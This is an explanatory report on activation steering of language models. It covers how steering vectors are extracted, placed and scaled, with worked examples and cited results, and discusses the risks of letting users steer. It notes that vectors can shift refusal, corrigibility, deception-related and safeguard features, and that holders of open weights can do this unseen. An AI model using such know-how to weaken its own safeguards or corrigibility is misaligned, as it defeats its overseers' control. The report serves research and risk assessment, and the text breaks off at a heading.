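# Activation Steering: Which Concepts Can Be Steered, and the Risks of Letting Users Do It

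## What activation steering is

Activation steering is a technique for changing what a language model writes by adding a chosen list of numbers to the model's internal state while it runs. The model's weights, the billions of numbers set during training, don't change, so the model behaves as it originally did once the addition stops. Researchers have used the technique to make models talk about weddings, give more truthful answers, and refuse more or fewer requests. The technique in its present form dates from 2023.

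### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model turns each token, which is a word or piece of a word, into a list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers. Every list in a given model has the same length. In GPT-2-XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter OpenAI model used in many early steering experiments, that length is 1,600 numbers. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's list into a probability for every token that could come next. It picks one of these tokens, appends it to the text and runs again.

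An *activation* is the list of numbers the model has computed for one token at one layer. Almost all current language models are transformers, and in a transformer a layer does not replace the list it receives. It computes an update and adds it. One part of the layer, attention, brings in information from other tokens; another, the multilayer perceptron or MLP, transforms each token's list on its own. Leaving out some rescaling, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on model internals, write the step from one layer to the next as

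*activation after layer ℓ = activation after layer ℓ−1 + attention update + MLP update*

This running total is the *residual stream*. Every layer takes its input from it and adds its output to it, so the activation at layer 20 is the token's starting list plus everything the first twenty layers contributed. Steering slips one more term into the sum:

*h′ = h + αv*

Here *h* is the activation, *v* is the *steering vector* (a list of the same length) and *α* is the *steering strength*. The later layers compute on the sum, so the added vector affects them in the same way as one added by an earlier layer. Because models differ in the usual size of their activations, a strength of 5 is hard to interpret by itself and is best stated relative to that size.

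To steer a model usefully, researchers need some idea of which numbers to add. Single positions in the list mostly don't stand for single concepts. Each tends to respond to several things with no apparent connection, and the residual stream's arithmetic gives no special role to single positions over mixtures of them. So researchers look for directions. A *direction* is a line in the space of activations that mixes the coordinates in fixed proportions, as north-east does on a map.

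In an invented example where each activation has only two numbers, the direction for love is (0.6, 0.8) and the direction for formality is (0.8, −0.6). We measure how far an activation lies along a direction by multiplying the two position by position and adding the products. A token whose activation is (2, 1) lies 1.2 + 0.8 = 2 along love and 1.6 − 0.6 = 1 along formality. Steering by adding three times the love direction changes the activation to (3.8, 3.4), which lies 5 along love but still 1 along formality, because the two directions are at right angles.

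Real models seem to represent far more concepts than their activations have dimensions. A space of 1,600 dimensions can fit only 1,600 directions that are exactly perpendicular to each other, but vastly more that are nearly perpendicular. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained small networks that stored extra concepts this way, which made the concepts interfere with each other. Steering toward one concept therefore also slightly affects others whose directions overlap with it, and steering harder affects them more.

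In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) at the AI company Anthropic gave a clearer picture of the scale of the packing in a commercial model by training sparse autoencoders on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second, smaller network that learns to rebuild each activation from a few active parts, and so finds directions without anyone labelling them first. The largest SAE had about 34 million candidate directions, or *features*, of which fewer than 300 were active on an average token. This inventory was rough, as some 65 per cent of the features never became active in a sample of ten million tokens, and the rebuilt activations captured only around two thirds of the variation in the originals.

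### The linear representation hypothesis

Activation steering is based on the *linear representation hypothesis*, the idea that a concept corresponds to a direction in activation space, that its intensity corresponds to length along that direction, and that concepts combine by addition. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Chris Olah calls the last two properties "Intensity as Scaling" and "Composition as Addition" and argues that they matter more than whether each concept occupies a single line.

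The intuition is older than modern language models. In 2013 researchers found that taking a small network's word vector for "king", subtracting "man" and adding "woman" gave a vector close to "queen". How well such analogies worked depended a good deal on the test. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) note in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* that one well-known set of word vectors scored 75 per cent on the usual analogy questions but under 30 per cent on a larger collection.

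When a concept comes in degrees, as anger does, we can naturally read a vector's length as the amount of that concept. Named things, such as a particular bridge, don't come in degrees. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) suggests that for them, length is better understood as how salient the thing is for predicting the next token.

The idea that networks represent concepts as linear directions remains a hypothesis, and people mean different things by it. In the strong version, every concept a network uses is a linear direction. That is almost certainly false, since researchers have found days of the week arranged in a circle. The weak version, in which only some concepts are linear directions, is well supported but, as Lee and colleagues complain, so loose that hardly any finding could refute it. They want claims tied to a particular model, layer, concept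 definition and dataset. A network trained on the board game Othello shows why the definition matters. When researchers used simple linear readouts of its activations to tell whether a square held a black or a white piece, the readouts were right 62 to 75 per cent of the time. Accuracy reached 99 per cent when they asked instead whether the piece was "mine" or "yours". The network's direction represented a slightly different concept from the one the researchers first had in mind, and anyone who builds and names a steering control can likewise be wrong about which concept it controls.

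The hypothesis made steering look possible. If love is roughly the same direction in every sentence, someone can find that direction once and add it anywhere, without retraining the model. Barez and colleagues in turn count successful steering among the evidence for the weak version of the hypothesis. The mathematical arguments offer weaker support than their frequent citation implies. According to Lee and colleagues, the main derivations apply to a model's last layer, but steering usually works best around the middle layers.

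### Early history, 2023–2024

Earlier researchers had steered models with vectors found by optimisation, which required a separate search for each vector. In *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) instead ran a model on the words "Love" and "Hate", recorded the activations at one layer each time, and subtracted the "Hate" activations from the "Love" activations to get a steering vector. Without the vector, GPT-2-XL continued "I hate you because" with an insult, but when they added the vector to its activations, it continued with "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever."

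They called the method activation addition. When they added a vector for weddings at the best layer, more than 90 per cent of completions contained wedding-related words, compared with about 2 per cent without it. Other results were more modest. On a standard test of toxic text, the love-minus-hate approach lowered a model's average toxicity score from 0.134 to 0.112, but it also made the text less fluent, raising a measure of disfluency from 8.9 to 13.8.

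A few months later, *Representation Engineering* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2023) named the wider field and divided it into two activities, reading and control. Reading means finding a direction that tracks a concept and measuring how far activations lie along it. Control means changing the activations to change the behaviour. Zou and colleagues demonstrated reading on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions. Under standard scoring, Meta's largest Llama 2 chat model chose the right answer 29.9 per cent of the time. By reading a truthfulness direction from its activations instead, they could identify the right answer up to 69.8 per cent of the time. The activations clearly contained information that the model's choices did not reflect. The paper calls this gap dishonesty, which is a strong word for it.

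Being able to read a concept from a direction in a model's activations does not guarantee that the direction can be used to control it, as Zou and colleagues acknowledge. Activity along the direction may rise and fall with the concept without helping to produce it, and only an intervention can show whether it does. For honesty, control did work, and their methods raised accuracy on the same benchmark by 18.1 percentage points over the unmodified model.

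A practical weakness of activation addition was that it relied on a single pair of prompts. "Love" and "Hate" differ in more ways than one, and the subtraction keeps all of those differences. In *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023) averaged the difference over hundreds of pairs, so that the peculiarities of any one pair would tend to cancel out. They tested this on Llama 2 chat models with seven behaviours, including refusal, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and corrigibility (accepting correction or modification). Past a certain steering strength, both human readers and automatic scores rated the writing as worse.

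Most people who know about steering first heard of it in May 2024, when Anthropic let the public talk to a steered model for 24 hours. Templeton and colleagues had found a feature that became active at mentions or pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge, and Anthropic increased that feature's activation. Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude* reports that when asked how to spend ten dollars, the model recommended driving across the bridge and paying the toll. When asked for a love story, it wrote about a car longing to cross the bridge in fog. When asked what it imagined it looked like, it was likely to answer that it looked like the bridge.

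Anthropic called this a "precise, surgical change". That fairly describes what the engineers altered, but it fits the results less well, since the bridge came up in replies to most questions, relevant or not. A precise change to one feature can still affect behaviour very broadly, and anyone deciding whether to give users such a control has to consider that effect.

### How steering differs from prompting and fine-tuning

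Prompting changes the text a model receives and requires only a text box. Fine-tuning changes the model's weights through further training, so it requires either a copy of the weights or a *provider* (an organisation that runs a model and offers it to others) that will run the training for the customer. Steering changes the model's activations on every run for as long as someone keeps adding the vector. It requires access to those activations while the model runs, which ordinary chat windows and other text-only interfaces don't give.

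Steering also takes little computing time and is easy to adjust. Panickssery and colleagues computed a vector in under five minutes on one graphics processor, while fine-tuning on a thousand examples took ten minutes on two. Strengthening the effect requires changing a number, whereas a prompt would need new wording and fine-tuning would need another round of training. Steering can't always be separated from changing weights, though. Wehner, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2025) point out in *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models* that adding a constant vector inside an MLP is equivalent to editing its bias, one of its stored parameters.

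Steering can be combined with prompting. Panickssery and colleagues tested their vectors with and without a system prompt (a standing instruction placed before the conversation) that asked for the same behaviour. The figures below are the average probability, over 50 multiple-choice questions, that the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model gave to the answer showing the behaviour.

| Behaviour | Neither | Prompt only | Vector only | Both |
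|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrigibility | 0.57 | 0.79 | 0.83 | 0.93 |
| Preferring short-term rewards | 0.49 | 0.81 | 0.66 | 0.94 |
| Sycophancy | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.63 |

The vector worked slightly better than the instruction for corrigibility, while the instruction worked much better for short-term rewards. In both cases, combining them worked best. The sycophancy vector was meant to raise sycophancy but lowered it a little on this test. Fifty questions is a small sample and multiple choice is an artificial format, but the same method on the same model clearly worked much better for some behaviours than others.

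### User-side steering

In all the experiments so far, researchers or a company chose the vector. *User-side steering* is steering chosen by the person using the model. Golden Gate Claude came close to this, since visitors could click a logo to talk to the steered model, but Anthropic had picked the feature and set its strength.

A provider can let users steer a model through a control, such as a slider labeled "warmth", and a few products already do something similar. Wehner and colleagues list per-request adjustment as one of the technique's advantages, and suggest that such controls could help non-experts get a sense of how a model works. The provider decides which concepts to offer and the range of each slider, and can also keep records or remove the control. Users see a label and have to trust that the vector behind it matches.

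People can steer a model without a company offering them the feature if the model is *open-weight*, meaning that anyone can download its parameters. Someone who runs a copy on their own hardware can add any vector, at any layer and strength. The organisation that released the model does not see this and cannot stop it. A rule that works well for a steering slider on a company's website may therefore have no effect on a downloaded copy.

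This report covers which concepts respond to steering and what could follow if users control it. *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026) reports that the same intervention can work for one concept or prompt and fail for another, and that the right strength varies widely. A vector that works for weddings is therefore poor evidence that one will work for grief or deference to authority. Anthropic noted in its account of the Golden Gate Bridge feature that the same techniques can change the strength of features linked to dangerous code, criminal activity and deception. If a model's safeguards also depend on directions in its activations, a user's vector might affect them, which raises the question of who should be allowed to add one.

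## Building a steering vector and applying it

Anyone who wants to steer a model towards formal writing has to decide what counts as formal, collect formal and informal text, and turn the difference into a list of numbers, called a steering vector. They then choose where in the model to add the vector and how much of it to add. The arithmetic is easy, and most of the difficulty lies in choices that seem minor, such as the topic of the informal text.

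### Defining the concept and writing the contrast

Building a steering vector starts with a written definition of the concept, because one word can cover several concepts. "Formal" might mean polite, long-winded or free of contractions, and each meaning would give a different vector. The builder then writes two sets of texts or instructions, one with the concept and one without it, which together form a *contrast*. If all the formal texts are business letters and all the informal ones are about football, the vector will partly capture that difference in subject.

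To keep unrelated differences out of the vector, researchers usually hold everything else constant. *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?* (Robertson, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses a method first developed for character traits. A person defines the concept, and GPT-5 uses the definition to write five pairs of opposing instructions, 100 questions, and some extra questions reserved for testing. For formality, one pair might be "answer like a solicitor" and "answer like a friend". The model being steered then answers each of the 100 questions under both instructions in every pair, which gives 500 matched pairs of answers. Both answers in a pair respond to the same question, so the topic largely cancels out in the subtraction.

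The "without" side can hold either the opposite of the concept or ordinary text. Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026) tried both in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, having the model generate the ordinary text from an empty prompt. Joy minus depression moves a model towards joy and away from depression at once, and the two effects can't be separated later. Joy minus ordinary text avoids that, but it picks up any other way in which joyful text differs from the model's usual output, such as subject or format. Opposites suit a control with two named ends, like formal and casual. Mathematics has no obvious opposite, so ordinary text is the better comparison there.

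### Recording activations and subtracting

Next, the model processes or generates each text while a program copies its activations at one or more layers. An answer of 300 tokens yields 300 activations per layer, but the builder needs only one. Some researchers take the activation at the last token of the prompt, just before the answer starts. Others average over all the tokens of the answer. Robertson and colleagues got better steering from the average, though the last prompt token was more useful for choosing a layer.

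The simplest way to turn these activations into a vector is to average each set and subtract:

*v = mean(activations with the concept) − mean(activations without it)*

Steering then puts this *v* into the sum from before, at the layer that supplied the activations:

*h′ = h + αv*

Suppose activations had three numbers instead of thousands. Two formal answers have activations (5, 0, 3) and (3, 2, 3), so their mean is (4, 1, 3). Two casual answers have activations (1, 3, 1) and (3, 1, 1), with a mean of (2, 2, 1). Subtracting the casual mean from the formal mean gives *v* = (2, −1, 2), a vector of length 3.

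A new prompt produces the activation *h* = (3, 2, 1), whose length is about 3.7. To find its position along the formality direction, we multiply it by *v* as in the love example, then divide by the length of *v*, which is no longer 1. The result is 2. On the same scale, the casual answers average 1.3 and the formal ones 4.3.

| Strength α | Steered activation h′ | Position along formality | Length of αv relative to h |
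|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (3, 2, 1) | 2 | 0% |
| 0.5 | (4, 1.5, 2) | 3.5 | 40% |
| 2 | (7, 0, 5) | 8 | 160% |
| −1 | (1, 3, −1) | −1 | 80% |

A strength of 0.5 moves the activation about two thirds of the way to the average formal answer. A strength of 2 moves it to 8, well past the 5.3 of the more formal of the two recorded answers. At that strength, the added vector is longer than the activation, and later layers receive an activation unlike any in the data. The negative strength pushes towards casual writing and also overshoots the recorded answers.

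Some researchers first rescale *v* to length 1. The addition in the third row would then have a strength of 6 instead of 2, which is one reason strengths from different papers are hard to compare.

### Ways to extract a vector

*Difference in means*, which subtracts one mean from the other, is the usual first choice. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) reviews the common alternatives and chooses it as simple and well supported. The method requires no training and has no settings to tune. It works badly when the contrast pairs give different directions. For example, if formality in legal answers and formality in recipes correspond to different directions, the average may suit neither. Robertson and colleagues found this problem for some of their concepts.

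*Principal component analysis* (PCA) finds the line along which a set of points varies most. Zou and colleagues, who named representation engineering, applied it to the differences between matched pairs and kept the first component at each layer. PCA doesn't determine which direction along the line is formal, so someone has to check. It suits a builder who has matched pairs but doesn't know which half of each pair shows the concept. However, the largest variation among the pairs may come from something other than the concept, such as the length of the answers.

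A *linear probe* is a small classifier that predicts from an activation whether the concept is present. The usual kind, logistic regression, learns one weight for each number in the activation, and these weights can serve as the steering vector. Probes need labelled texts but not matched pairs, and they suit builders who also want to detect the concept. However, a probe can rely on any pattern that predicts the concept, including patterns that don't affect what the model writes. One early method for making answers more truthful used probes mainly to decide where to steer. It trained a probe for each attention head, selected the heads whose probes best distinguished true from false statements, and shifted those heads' activations along the difference in means.

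Linear probes assume that a flat boundary separates formal activations from casual ones. *Recursive Feature Machines* (RFMs) drop this assumption. Beaglehole, Boix-Adserà and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregate and conquer*, first fit a predictor that judges a new activation by its distance from labelled ones, with the nearest counting most. At each labelled activation they compute the predictor's gradient *g*, the direction in which a small change would alter the prediction fastest. They then combine the gradients into a square matrix:

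*M = average of g gᵀ*

This matrix has its largest values along the directions that matter most for the prediction. Beaglehole and colleagues use it to recompute the distances, giving more weight to differences along those directions. They then refit the predictor and repeat the process. The steering vector for that layer is the top eigenvector of the final matrix, which is roughly the direction to which the prediction is most sensitive.

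The method worked with as few as 64 labelled prompts per concept. It steered models towards particular programming languages and Shakespearean English, and Beaglehole and colleagues report that earlier contrastive methods failed on some of the concepts they tested. The nonlinear step does not always help, at least for detection. In detecting invented facts from the best single layer of Llama 3.1 8B, RFM scored 82.0 per cent to logistic regression's 71.0 on one test, but 91.6 to 92.8 on another. RFMs are worth trying when a linear probe does poorly, or when the labels come in degrees, as star ratings do.

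All of these methods start with a concept and look for its direction. A sparse autoencoder, the kind of network behind Golden Gate Claude, works the other way round. Its encoder turns an activation into a much longer list of feature values, *z*, and its decoder turns the list back into an approximate activation, *ĥ*. In a common form, which *SwordBench* (2026), a benchmark for steering image models, also uses, the two steps are

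*z = ReLU(Eh + b)* and *ĥ = Dz*

Here *E* and *D* are matrices that the network learns, *b* is a list of offsets, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each column of *D* is the vector that one feature contributes to the activation. Steering with an SAE feature means adding that feature's column to the activation.

Someone still has to pick the feature. Reading through labels is one way, and another is to let a contrast choose. One method in *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026) scores every feature by

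*|mean with − mean without| ÷ (variance with + variance without)*

A feature that averages 4 on formal text and 1 on casual text, with a variance of 1 in each set, scores 1.5. A feature that averages 10 and 2, with variances of 10 and 6, scores only 0.5 because its values vary much more, which makes the larger gap less reliable. A related method subtracts one set's mean feature values from the other's, sets all but the few largest increases and decreases to zero, and decodes the result into a single vector. *SwordBench* describes a filter that also drops any feature active in both sets, on the assumption that it represents the context and not the concept.

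SAE features suit exploration, when the builder doesn't yet know which concepts a model distinguishes. They have done worse at steering concepts chosen in advance. *AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) found that simple baselines outperformed SAE features at this. Steering vectors from other methods also don't seem to be made of the SAE features one would expect. *Behavior Is Not Representation* (Shukla) broke down steering vectors for 950 concepts into SAE features, and found that the features for the matching concept were among the top 20 at most 0.4 per cent of the time.

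Finally, the builder can train the vector itself. A program adds a starting vector to the activations, measures how probable this makes a desired piece of text, and adjusts the vector by gradient descent to make the text more probable. The model's weights stay fixed. This method doesn't need a large set of contrasting examples. *Do safety-relevant LLM steering vectors optimized on a single example generalize?* reports that vectors trained on one example can change a model's behaviour on many other inputs. Robertson and colleagues list the drawbacks as more complicated training, more settings to tune and a vector that is harder to interpret.

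A loss of interpretability can show up when people use a direction to detect a concept. In *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models*, Hsu, Beaglehole and colleagues (2026) tested two fine-tuning methods that each learn a single direction per layer from examples of desired text. Averaged over layers, these directions detected the relevant concept with 68 to 74 per cent accuracy, compared with 66 to 68 per cent for random directions and 93 to 97 per cent for RFM directions. The gap was much smaller at the best layer, where the fine-tuned directions reached 89 to 97 per cent. A builder who wants one direction to both steer and detect a concept is still better off extracting it from a contrast. Training is more useful when only the effect on the text matters.

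The choice of extraction method may matter less for steering than the complexity of these methods suggests. Hsu and colleagues compared difference in means, logistic regression and RFM on eleven tasks and four models, using one fixed steering strength per task. Difference in means had the best average on two models and logistic regression on the other two. On the largest model, Llama 3.1 70B, all three methods scored between 74 and 77 per cent.

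### Choosing the layer and the tokens

The best layer to steer at depends on the concept, so a comparison that uses one layer for every concept can make some look unsteerable when they aren't. Trying every layer takes a lot of compute, because each trial requires generating steered answers and having another model grade them.

Robertson and colleagues found a way to narrow the search with less computation. At each layer, they calculated the average cosine similarity between the 500 difference vectors from their matched pairs. Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. Steering was much more likely to work well at layers with high average similarity. This check requires no steered text, and a search guided by it needed 39.8 per cent fewer trials, on average, to get within 5 per cent of the best result.

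A builder can also add a vector at several layers or at all of them, as Beaglehole and colleagues do. But an addition at layer 10 changes the activations that reach layer 11, so a layer 11 vector computed from unsteered activations no longer quite matches the activations it is added to. One remedy is to compute the vectors in layer order, recording each layer's activations with the earlier additions already in place.

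In *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller*, Nguyen, Vu and colleagues (2025) compare ordinary steering to a controller that corrects in proportion to the current error, like a heater whose output depends only on how cold the room is now. If there is a steady draught, the room settles a little below the target temperature. They argue that steering leaves a similar lasting error as activations pass through the layers. Their remedy, borrowed from engineering, adds a term that accumulates past errors, which removes the lasting error, and another that reacts to how fast the error is changing, which limits overshoot.

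The choice of tokens is less settled. Turner and colleagues added their vector at a single token position. Taimeskhanov and colleagues add theirs at every position in the prompt in most of their experiments, and only at the last position in others. The same strength should generally have more effect when applied to more tokens, since attention lets each new token draw on all the earlier ones. A strength is therefore hard to interpret unless the builder also records which tokens were steered.

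### Setting the strength and reading the output

Too little strength leaves the text unchanged, and some strengths change the model internally without visibly changing what it writes. *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure* (2026), a study of mathematical concepts, steered models, had the unsteered model read the resulting text, and measured how far that text lay along each concept's direction. In a 7-billion-parameter model, this measure moved the intended way for 36 of 53 concepts. Anyone who checked only this internal measure would have thought that most of the controls worked, but the name of the steered concept never appeared more than 0.01 times per hundred words, with or without steering.

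Taimeskhanov and colleagues give the fullest account of what happens as steering strength increases. They derived the effect mathematically for a simplified model, then tested their account on eleven real models, using difference-in-means vectors for twelve concepts, including joy, lying and mathematics. The share of answers showing the concept mostly follows an S-shaped curve, changing little at first, then rising steeply and levelling off.

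As steering strength increases, the probability of most individual words rises, peaks and then falls as a few words come to dominate. In the simplified model, words unrelated to the concept peak before related ones, which leaves a useful range of strengths where the concept is prominent and the vocabulary is still varied.

Even weak steering makes a model slightly worse at predicting text. Taimeskhanov and colleagues measured how well steered models predicted a million tokens of web text, and the error rose whether the steering strength *α* was positive or negative. In theory, the increase near zero is proportional to *α²*, so doubling a small strength quadruples the damage, and a very small strength does almost none. They conclude that steering always hurts overall performance, meaning text prediction in general. A steered model can still improve at the task its vector targets, as Zou and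 colleagues' model did on truthfulness.

At extreme strengths, the model stops responding to the prompt. Transformer layers rescale each activation to a standard size before using it. In the three-number example, a strength of 200 gives (403, −198, 401), which is almost the same as *v* once both are rescaled. Any other prompt would give nearly the same result, so the model would produce much the same words whatever anyone asked.

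This isn't useful for generating text, but it is an easy way to see what a vector contains. At a strength of 200, the most likely next words included "happiness", "ecstatic" and "laughter" for the joy vector, and "algebra" and "Pythagorean" for the mathematics vector. The optimism vector gave "cheerful" and "optimism", but also "religious", which suggests that the contrast used to build it may have captured something besides optimism.

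Taimeskhanov and colleagues suggest setting the strength by first finding the highest value before the text degenerates or loses its connection to the prompt. Within that range, the builder decides how much loss of quality is acceptable and picks the strength that expresses the concept most while staying within that limit. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) supports choosing a middle value, because on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model the combined score for concept, fluency and following instructions peaked at moderate strengths, most clearly for broadly defined targets.

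Steering can greatly reduce the quality of a model's answers. In *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025), steered answers averaged 49.3 for coherence and 44.0 for relevance to the topic, compared with about 88 and 80 for prompted answers. These averages include behaviours that steering handles badly, such as imitating public figures, so steering a well-chosen concept at a well-chosen strength should give better results.

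Builders have to check for the damage separately, because a score for the concept won't reveal it. An answer can be thoroughly formal yet fail to address the question. *A Sober Look at Steering Vectors for LLMs*, a 2024 post by researchers who had repeatedly seen steering degrade models, recommends two checks that take little compute: running the steered model on small versions of standard benchmarks, and measuring its perplexity (how badly it predicts text) on well-written conversations. According to the post, many papers on steering either skip such tests or use ones that understate the harm. Neither check can easily replace reading a sample of answers to the questions set aside at the start.

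### One direction, four tasks

Changing the strength of a steering vector can change which behaviour it steers for. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) trained a single vector and added it to a common language model at four different strengths. Each strength steered for only one of four different tasks, such as writing with negative sentiment. A user who turned up a slider built on this vector, expecting more of the same behaviour, would get a different one.

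In a second experiment, Hewitt trained two vectors that each steered well for one task. Adding the two vectors made the model do a third task, unrelated to either. Chris Olah put two properties at the centre of the linear representation hypothesis. The first experiment violated the property that intensity corresponds to length, and the second violated the property that concepts combine by addition.

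One objection is that Hewitt's vectors are unnatural, because gradient descent searched for directions with this odd behaviour, and they may have little to do with the directions a model uses for its own concepts. Hewitt disagrees that other vectors are more natural. An average of activations in a space with thousands of dimensions is also strange, because it may be far from the activation of any actual text. Hewitt adds that trained vectors steer better than difference-in-means vectors, preserve more of the text's quality and interfere less with other behaviour. Hewitt thinks anyone who believes naturalness matters should define it formally and show that the definition rules out these counterexamples, and accepts that such a definition may exist.

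The experiments show that a model can respond to one direction in four unrelated ways. They don't show how often this happens with vectors that weren't trained to cause it, and Hewitt grants that some directions may be truly linear. Taimeskhanov and colleagues found mostly S-shaped curves for difference-in-means vectors, which is direct evidence that increasing the strength of these vectors usually produces more of the same concept. But at some layers and strengths, the output became mostly punctuation.

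There is also a geometrical argument for difference in means. Its vector runs from the average of one set of real activations to the average of another, so a modest strength moves the activation towards those recorded from the model's own formal answers. A trained vector may instead move it anywhere that produces the right words. This argument weakens as the strength grows, because the activation eventually passes beyond all the recorded answers, as it did at a strength of 2 in the worked example.

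Difference in means seems the safer default for a control with a range of settings, and a trained vector seems the better choice for a fixed setting where performance matters most. Hewitt's result is a good reason to test either kind of vector at every strength offered, because a vector that works at two strengths may have a different effect between or beyond them.

### Letting the strength vary

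A fixed strength applies the same amount of steering to every token, including those that need none. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that uniform steering for honesty and compassion made Qwen3.6-27B's answers less coherent as the strength rose. Adaptive methods keep the direction fixed and recompute the strength from the activation at each token.

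Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering*, use a gate *g* between 0 and 1, which blends the original activation with the steered one:

*(1 − g)h + g(h + αv) = h + gαv*

A gate of 0 leaves the token unchanged and a gate of 1 applies the full strength. A logistic classifier at each layer sets the gate's value. Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues train it to distinguish texts that need steering from ordinary texts. In their illustration, a vector for "pear" applied at a uniform strength put pears into the output whatever the prompt. With the gate, pears appeared only when the prompt was about fruit.

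Hsu and colleagues replace the gate with a strength that can take any value, including a negative one:

*α = c · h + b*

They call the learned list *c*, together with the constant *b*, a *sensing vector*. They learn one for each layer from ten examples of desired text per task, while the model and the steering vector stay fixed. For example, if *c* is (0, 0.5, 0) and *b* is 0, the activation (3, 2, 1) gets a strength of 1 and (3, −2, 1) gets −1. Because the strength can change sign, parts of one answer can be steered in opposite directions. In one test, a single steering vector per layer shifted sentiment in opposite directions in two fields of a structured record, and the model kept the required format.

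The table gives average accuracy in per cent over Hsu and colleagues' eleven tasks, each with 50 test prompts.

| Vector | Strength | Qwen 2.5 (7 billion parameters) | Llama 3.1 (70 billion) | Llama 3.1 (8 billion) | Llama 3.2 (1 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | Fixed | 69.0 | 74.6 | 75.9 | 46.8 |
| Difference in means | Adaptive | 82.2 | 87.2 | 77.5 | 58.6 |
| Logistic regression | Fixed | 66.3 | 76.3 | 74.3 | 55.1 |
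| Logistic regression | Adaptive | 80.2 | 83.6 | 81.6 | 58.9 |
| RFM | Fixed | 65.1 | 74.4 | 73.8 | 51.3 |
| RFM | Adaptive | 86.5 | 88.0 | 83.6 | 58.9 |
| Random direction | Fixed | 32.0 | 35.6 | 24.7 | 22.9 |
| Random direction | Adaptive | 72.4 | 65.6 | 63.1 | 46.5 |

Most of the improvement came from complex tasks. With RFM vectors, average accuracy on step-by-step mathematics rose from 42 to 76 per cent, while positive sentiment rose only from 86 to 87.5. The fixed strength did slightly better on ornate vocabulary. A builder who only wants to change tone or style may therefore gain little from the sensing vectors, though learning them on Llama 3.1 8B took 195 seconds, compared with 3,910 seconds to search for a good fixed strength.

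When Hsu and colleagues tried the gate on the same tasks, it did about as well as a fixed strength. Those tasks called for steering on every prompt, which left the gate little to do, so the result isn't evidence against using one to protect unrelated prompts.

The most surprising result in the table is that random directions with an adaptive strength scored between 63 and 72 per cent on the three larger models, not far below some of the properly extracted vectors at a fixed strength. A direction with no connection to the task can evidently steer a model if something else controls the timing and amount well enough. The sensing vector, which has thousands of trained numbers per layer, accounts for much of the effect. Successful steering with an adaptive strength is therefore poor evidence that the direction represents the concept, which fits Hewitt's warning.

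An AI model has since arrived at much the same technique. After a prompt to improve the mathematics of a small Qwen model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra wrote a program that edited the smaller model's weights, and a popular blog post presented this as a new way of optimising networks. Wang, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *A closer look at "Sparks of Weight-Space Programming"*, show that the edit amounts to steering with an adaptive strength. Astra had found that the small model kept repeating itself, written short pairs of texts with and without repetition, and built a direction from the contrast. The equivalence is easy to see. If an MLP computes *Wx* and someone changes the weights *W* to *W + vcᵀ*, the output becomes

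*Wx + (c · x)v*

This is the old output plus the vector *v*, scaled by an amount that depends on the current activations. Wang and colleagues improved the result by training the sensing vector. They also found that Astra's short artificial texts gave a substantially better direction than the small model's own answers, so matched pairs from the model itself are not always the best source of a contrast.

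### Steering several concepts at once

The simplest way to steer two concepts is to add both vectors, each with its own strength:

*h′ = h + α₁v₁ + α₂v₂*

This causes problems when the vectors overlap. Suppose the three-number model also has a warmth vector, (1, 2, 2). Adding it once moves the activation by 1.3 along the formality direction, so warmer answers also become more formal. Subtracting four ninths of the formality vector from the warmth vector removes this overlap by making the two perpendicular. But the subtraction does not determine what the later layers do with the sum, as Hewitt's second experiment shows.

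Plain addition seems to work better with some vectors than with others. Beaglehole and colleagues combined RFM vectors at every layer and got, for example, dishonest answers in Shakespearean English, although two earlier groups had reported that combining vectors failed. Hoppe, Khachaturov and colleagues (2026), in *Controllable and explainable personality sliders for LLMs at inference time*, found that plain addition failed for the Big Five personality traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. According to them, this happens because adding a vector for one trait shifts the activations, and the probe behind the next trait's vector was not trained on shifted activations.

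They solve this by training the probes one after another. They train the first trait's probe as usual and take its direction as a steering vector. They then record activations for the second trait both with and without the first vector, adding it at random strengths, and train the second probe on the mixture. The third probe is trained on activations shifted by both earlier vectors, and later probes follow the same pattern. Each new probe's direction must therefore identify its own trait however strongly the earlier vectors are applied. Hoppe and colleagues report that the resulting vectors do better than plain addition at producing the intended personality and keeping the text coherent.

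Hoppe and colleagues choose the layer for each trait automatically, by how well it separates activations with the trait from those without. Their lay summary compares the finished system to a mixing board, on which a user can raise extraversion and lower agreeableness without retraining the model. They also search for lower and upper limits on each trait's strength, within which the text stays stable. Limits found for one trait at a time would not be enough, because a user could set all five traits to their limits at once. Five perpendicular vectors of equal length add up to one about 2.2 times as long (the square root of five), which could move the model well outside the range where its text stays stable.

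## Estimating whether a concept can be steered

If a builder tries to steer a model towards loneliness and gets ordinary text, they can't tell whether the model has no usable direction for loneliness or the vector missed it. Experiments that steer hundreds of concepts by the same procedure help distinguish these explanations, and some provide measurements that a builder can make before generating any steered text.

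### The 512-concept benchmark

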